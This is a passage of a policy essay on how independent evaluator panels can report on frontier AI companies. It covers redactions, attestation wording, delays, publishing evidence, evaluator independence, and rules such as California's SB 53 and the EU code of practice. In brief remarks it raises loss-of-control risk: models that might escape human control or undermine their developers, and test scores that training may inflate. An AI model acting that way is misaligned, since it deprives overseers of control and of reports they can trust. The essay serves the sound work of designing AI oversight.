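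The right to announce redactions achieves about two-thirds of what guaranteed publication would. It might still be the better contract, because a company that can't cut anything from a report has good reason to show the panel less. If guaranteed publication reduced the panel's detection rate from 60% to below 42%, the public would be better off with a contract that allowed redactions and let the panel announce them.

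A company veto does less harm when the panel issues single reports than when it maintains a standing all-clear. If the company blocks a bad report, the public gets no report, as after a silent exit, and isn't falsely reassured. The worst arrangement is a standing all-clear that stays on the website until the company agrees to its removal.

METR's October 2026 terms are closest to the redaction contract. Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic won't be able to silence its evaluators. That proved true of METR's conclusions in November, but not of most of its evidence.

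### Dates, grades and delays

If a panel issues its statements in fixed wording on fixed dates, readers can notice when the wording changes or a statement is missing. If it published only when a company released a model, readers could not tell whether a period without statements meant that there was nothing to release or that the panel had found something. METR designed its four-company assessment to be repeated periodically rather than to accompany releases, which would remove this ambiguity if the dates were public.

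With quarterly statements, a problem would stay undisclosed for about 45 days on average, even if the panel spotted it at once. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A panel could add an immediate notice for serious incidents, but the timing of the notice would reveal some information. It could reasonably keep the quarterly schedule for ordinary matters and accept that disclosure when the danger is urgent.

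An attestation with fixed wording also needs a standard description of the work behind it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every AI evaluation come with a standard card covering who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Most existing reports omitted important information of this kind, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access. If the card has the same fields every time, readers can notice when one is left empty.

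The panel should have several grades of attestation, as accountants and nuclear inspectors do. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research section has a useful intermediate wording, "all redactions that were important to our conclusions are described". This lets a reviewer acknowledge that some redactions mattered while assuring readers that none of those were hidden. The panel also needs a grade for "we could not tell", which it should use regularly for routine reasons so that readers don't come to take it as a sign of guilt.

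Refused access should have a fixed consequence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite international and American auditing standards. Those standards are milder than the recommendation suggests. They mostly require an auditor who can't get evidence to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, rather than assume that the client is hiding something. The milder rule seems right for a first refusal, because a company may have a good reason, such as protecting an employee's privacy. A company that refuses the same request every quarter deserves more suspicion.

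Exits are easier to handle. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker that shows each company's auditor, safety policies and latest audit conclusions. If the tracker listed a company from the day it signed the contract, the public would see its exit when its auditor's name disappeared, and nobody would need permission to announce it. Listing companies at the start would also avoid a problem with METR's pilot, where outsiders can't tell which other companies may have begun taking part.

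Panels will sometimes issue statements late for innocent reasons. Under the redaction contract, a missing statement raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 82% if 1% of statements lapse by accident, but only to 48% if 5% do. The contract could list acceptable reasons for delay in advance, such as illness, an unfixed security hole or a dispute over redactions, and let the panel post a standard notice with a new date no more than 30 days later.

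A company could abuse this by starting a dispute whenever it disliked a draft. The arbitrator therefore needs a deadline too, after which the panel publishes everything except the disputed passages and states that they are missing.

Finally, the panel could promise to release the full report later. Many commercial secrets in AI lose their value within a couple of years, and a company can usually fix a security hole sooner than that. Some material, such as instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, should never be released. Publication after two years would be too late to warn anyone about the models in question, but it would still give the panel a reason to be honest now.

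### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

All of these terms assume that the panel knows how to look for the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, doubts that anyone knows how to look for loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape human control. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine its developers. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions.

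This is the most serious objection to attestations because it concerns the detection rate, and a better contract can't make up for a panel that misses most problems. If a panel would find only 10% of loss-of-control problems, guaranteed publication would leave a risk of 9.1%, slightly more than the risk under a company veto with a detection rate of 60%.

Cotra argues that outsiders should therefore concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgment.

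Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, which they rarely discuss with each other in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. Everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. An evaluator that publishes only a verdict could do a bad job for years without anyone noticing.

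Anthropic's answer is that some of the evidence, such as details of its computing power and training, would help competitors or malicious actors.

Cotra and Anthropic are partly describing the same effect, which is that competitors learn from what a company publishes. Cotra counts this as a benefit and Anthropic as a danger. Who is right depends on what the competitors would learn. A better way to catch a misbehaving model would make them safer, but learning how the company doubled its rate of progress would make them faster and leave everyone less time to work on safety. That danger is a respectable reason for secrecy, although a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument.

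An outside panel is most useful for evidence that would do both. Cotra accepts that capacity limits and redactions will prevent perfect transparency. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, for instance, included a methods appendix but not METR's prompts or code. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarizes, says evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but hold back details such as biological and cyber test sets, or successful tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

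A panel should publish evidence by default and use attestations only for what it can't publish. If it withholds a tenth of a report and attests that the missing part doesn't change the conclusions, readers can judge its reasoning from the rest, so the attestation is fairly easy to believe. If it withholds nine-tenths, readers have to rely mostly on the panel's reputation.

### Few companies, goodwill and false comfort

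There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a withdrawn attestation clearly implicates one of them. A panel might try to reduce this effect with a joint statement, for example that no model at any of four companies had crossed a threshold. If each company independently had a 10% chance of having a model past the threshold, and the panel would always detect it and withdraw the statement, a withdrawal would raise the chance to about 29% for each company.

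The three innocent companies would hate this and could clear themselves by issuing denials, which would expose the fourth. Something similar happened when Meta denied having received a British encryption order and Google wouldn't. The panel could forbid individual denials, but it is simpler to accept that the public will learn which company has the problem, and to decide beforehand which facts are worth exposing this way.

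Another objection is that evaluators have access only as long as the company wants them there. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

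Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would ordinarily have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, as Gyges acknowledges, and its criticisms of Anthropic this year show that it can be frank despite these ties. But readers can't know whether it would still be frank if it were likely to lose all its access as a result.

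Funding is the easier part of this problem. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no assessor depended on a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would get the fund started. Assessors would then depend on the industry as a whole, which is better, though the industry may share an interest in mild reports. The fund also wouldn't give assessors access to the companies. For that, the panel needs a contract with a long notice period, or a law.

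The last objection is that attestations would reassure people too much. A dangerous company could satisfy all three sample attestations. The panel could truthfully say that it knew of nothing important missing from the report if it had seen little, that no model had crossed a threshold if the thresholds were lenient, and that the company had refused no requests if the panel had asked for nothing difficult. Most readers would see three reassuring sentences and a signature. Experiments with accountants' reports suggest that many wouldn't look further, although an explicit comparison with a higher level of assurance helps.

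The company would also have good reason to advertise the result. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win customers, which would encourage companies to take part but also to look for the easiest auditor. They suggest standard contract terms to make this harder. A panel could also let the company quote the panel's attestations only in full, including the statement of what it didn't examine.

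### What laws and pledges require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a legal duty to explain redactions. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and must also publish a report when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security or public safety. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

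SB 53's redaction rule covers the documents developers must publish, not an outside evaluator's report. The law doesn't require outside assessment. A large developer must disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators, but it may lawfully report that it involved none. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

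Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain in detail what that means. Companies may cut commercially sensitive material from the published summaries of their safety reports without telling the public what they cut or why. The EU's AI Office receives a fuller version. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the code and the EU's AI Act as implying a need for independent auditors.

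Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged, as Anthropic describes it, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That could mean a three-week test or a permanent desk in the office, so the pledge means little until a company publishes the contract. Evaluators have begun to write their own standards, which would help. One, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, how their access was limited and what publishing restrictions they accepted.

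The rules may soon change. ARI counts three American states with laws on safety frameworks, and wants the federal government to hold every framework to minimum standards. That would make it harder for a company to keep a threshold attestation true by setting lenient thresholds. Under OpenAI's proposal, federal law would override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal specifies this override far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. If Congress overrode SB 53 without copying its rule on redactions, American developers would no longer have their clearest legal duty to explain what they redact.
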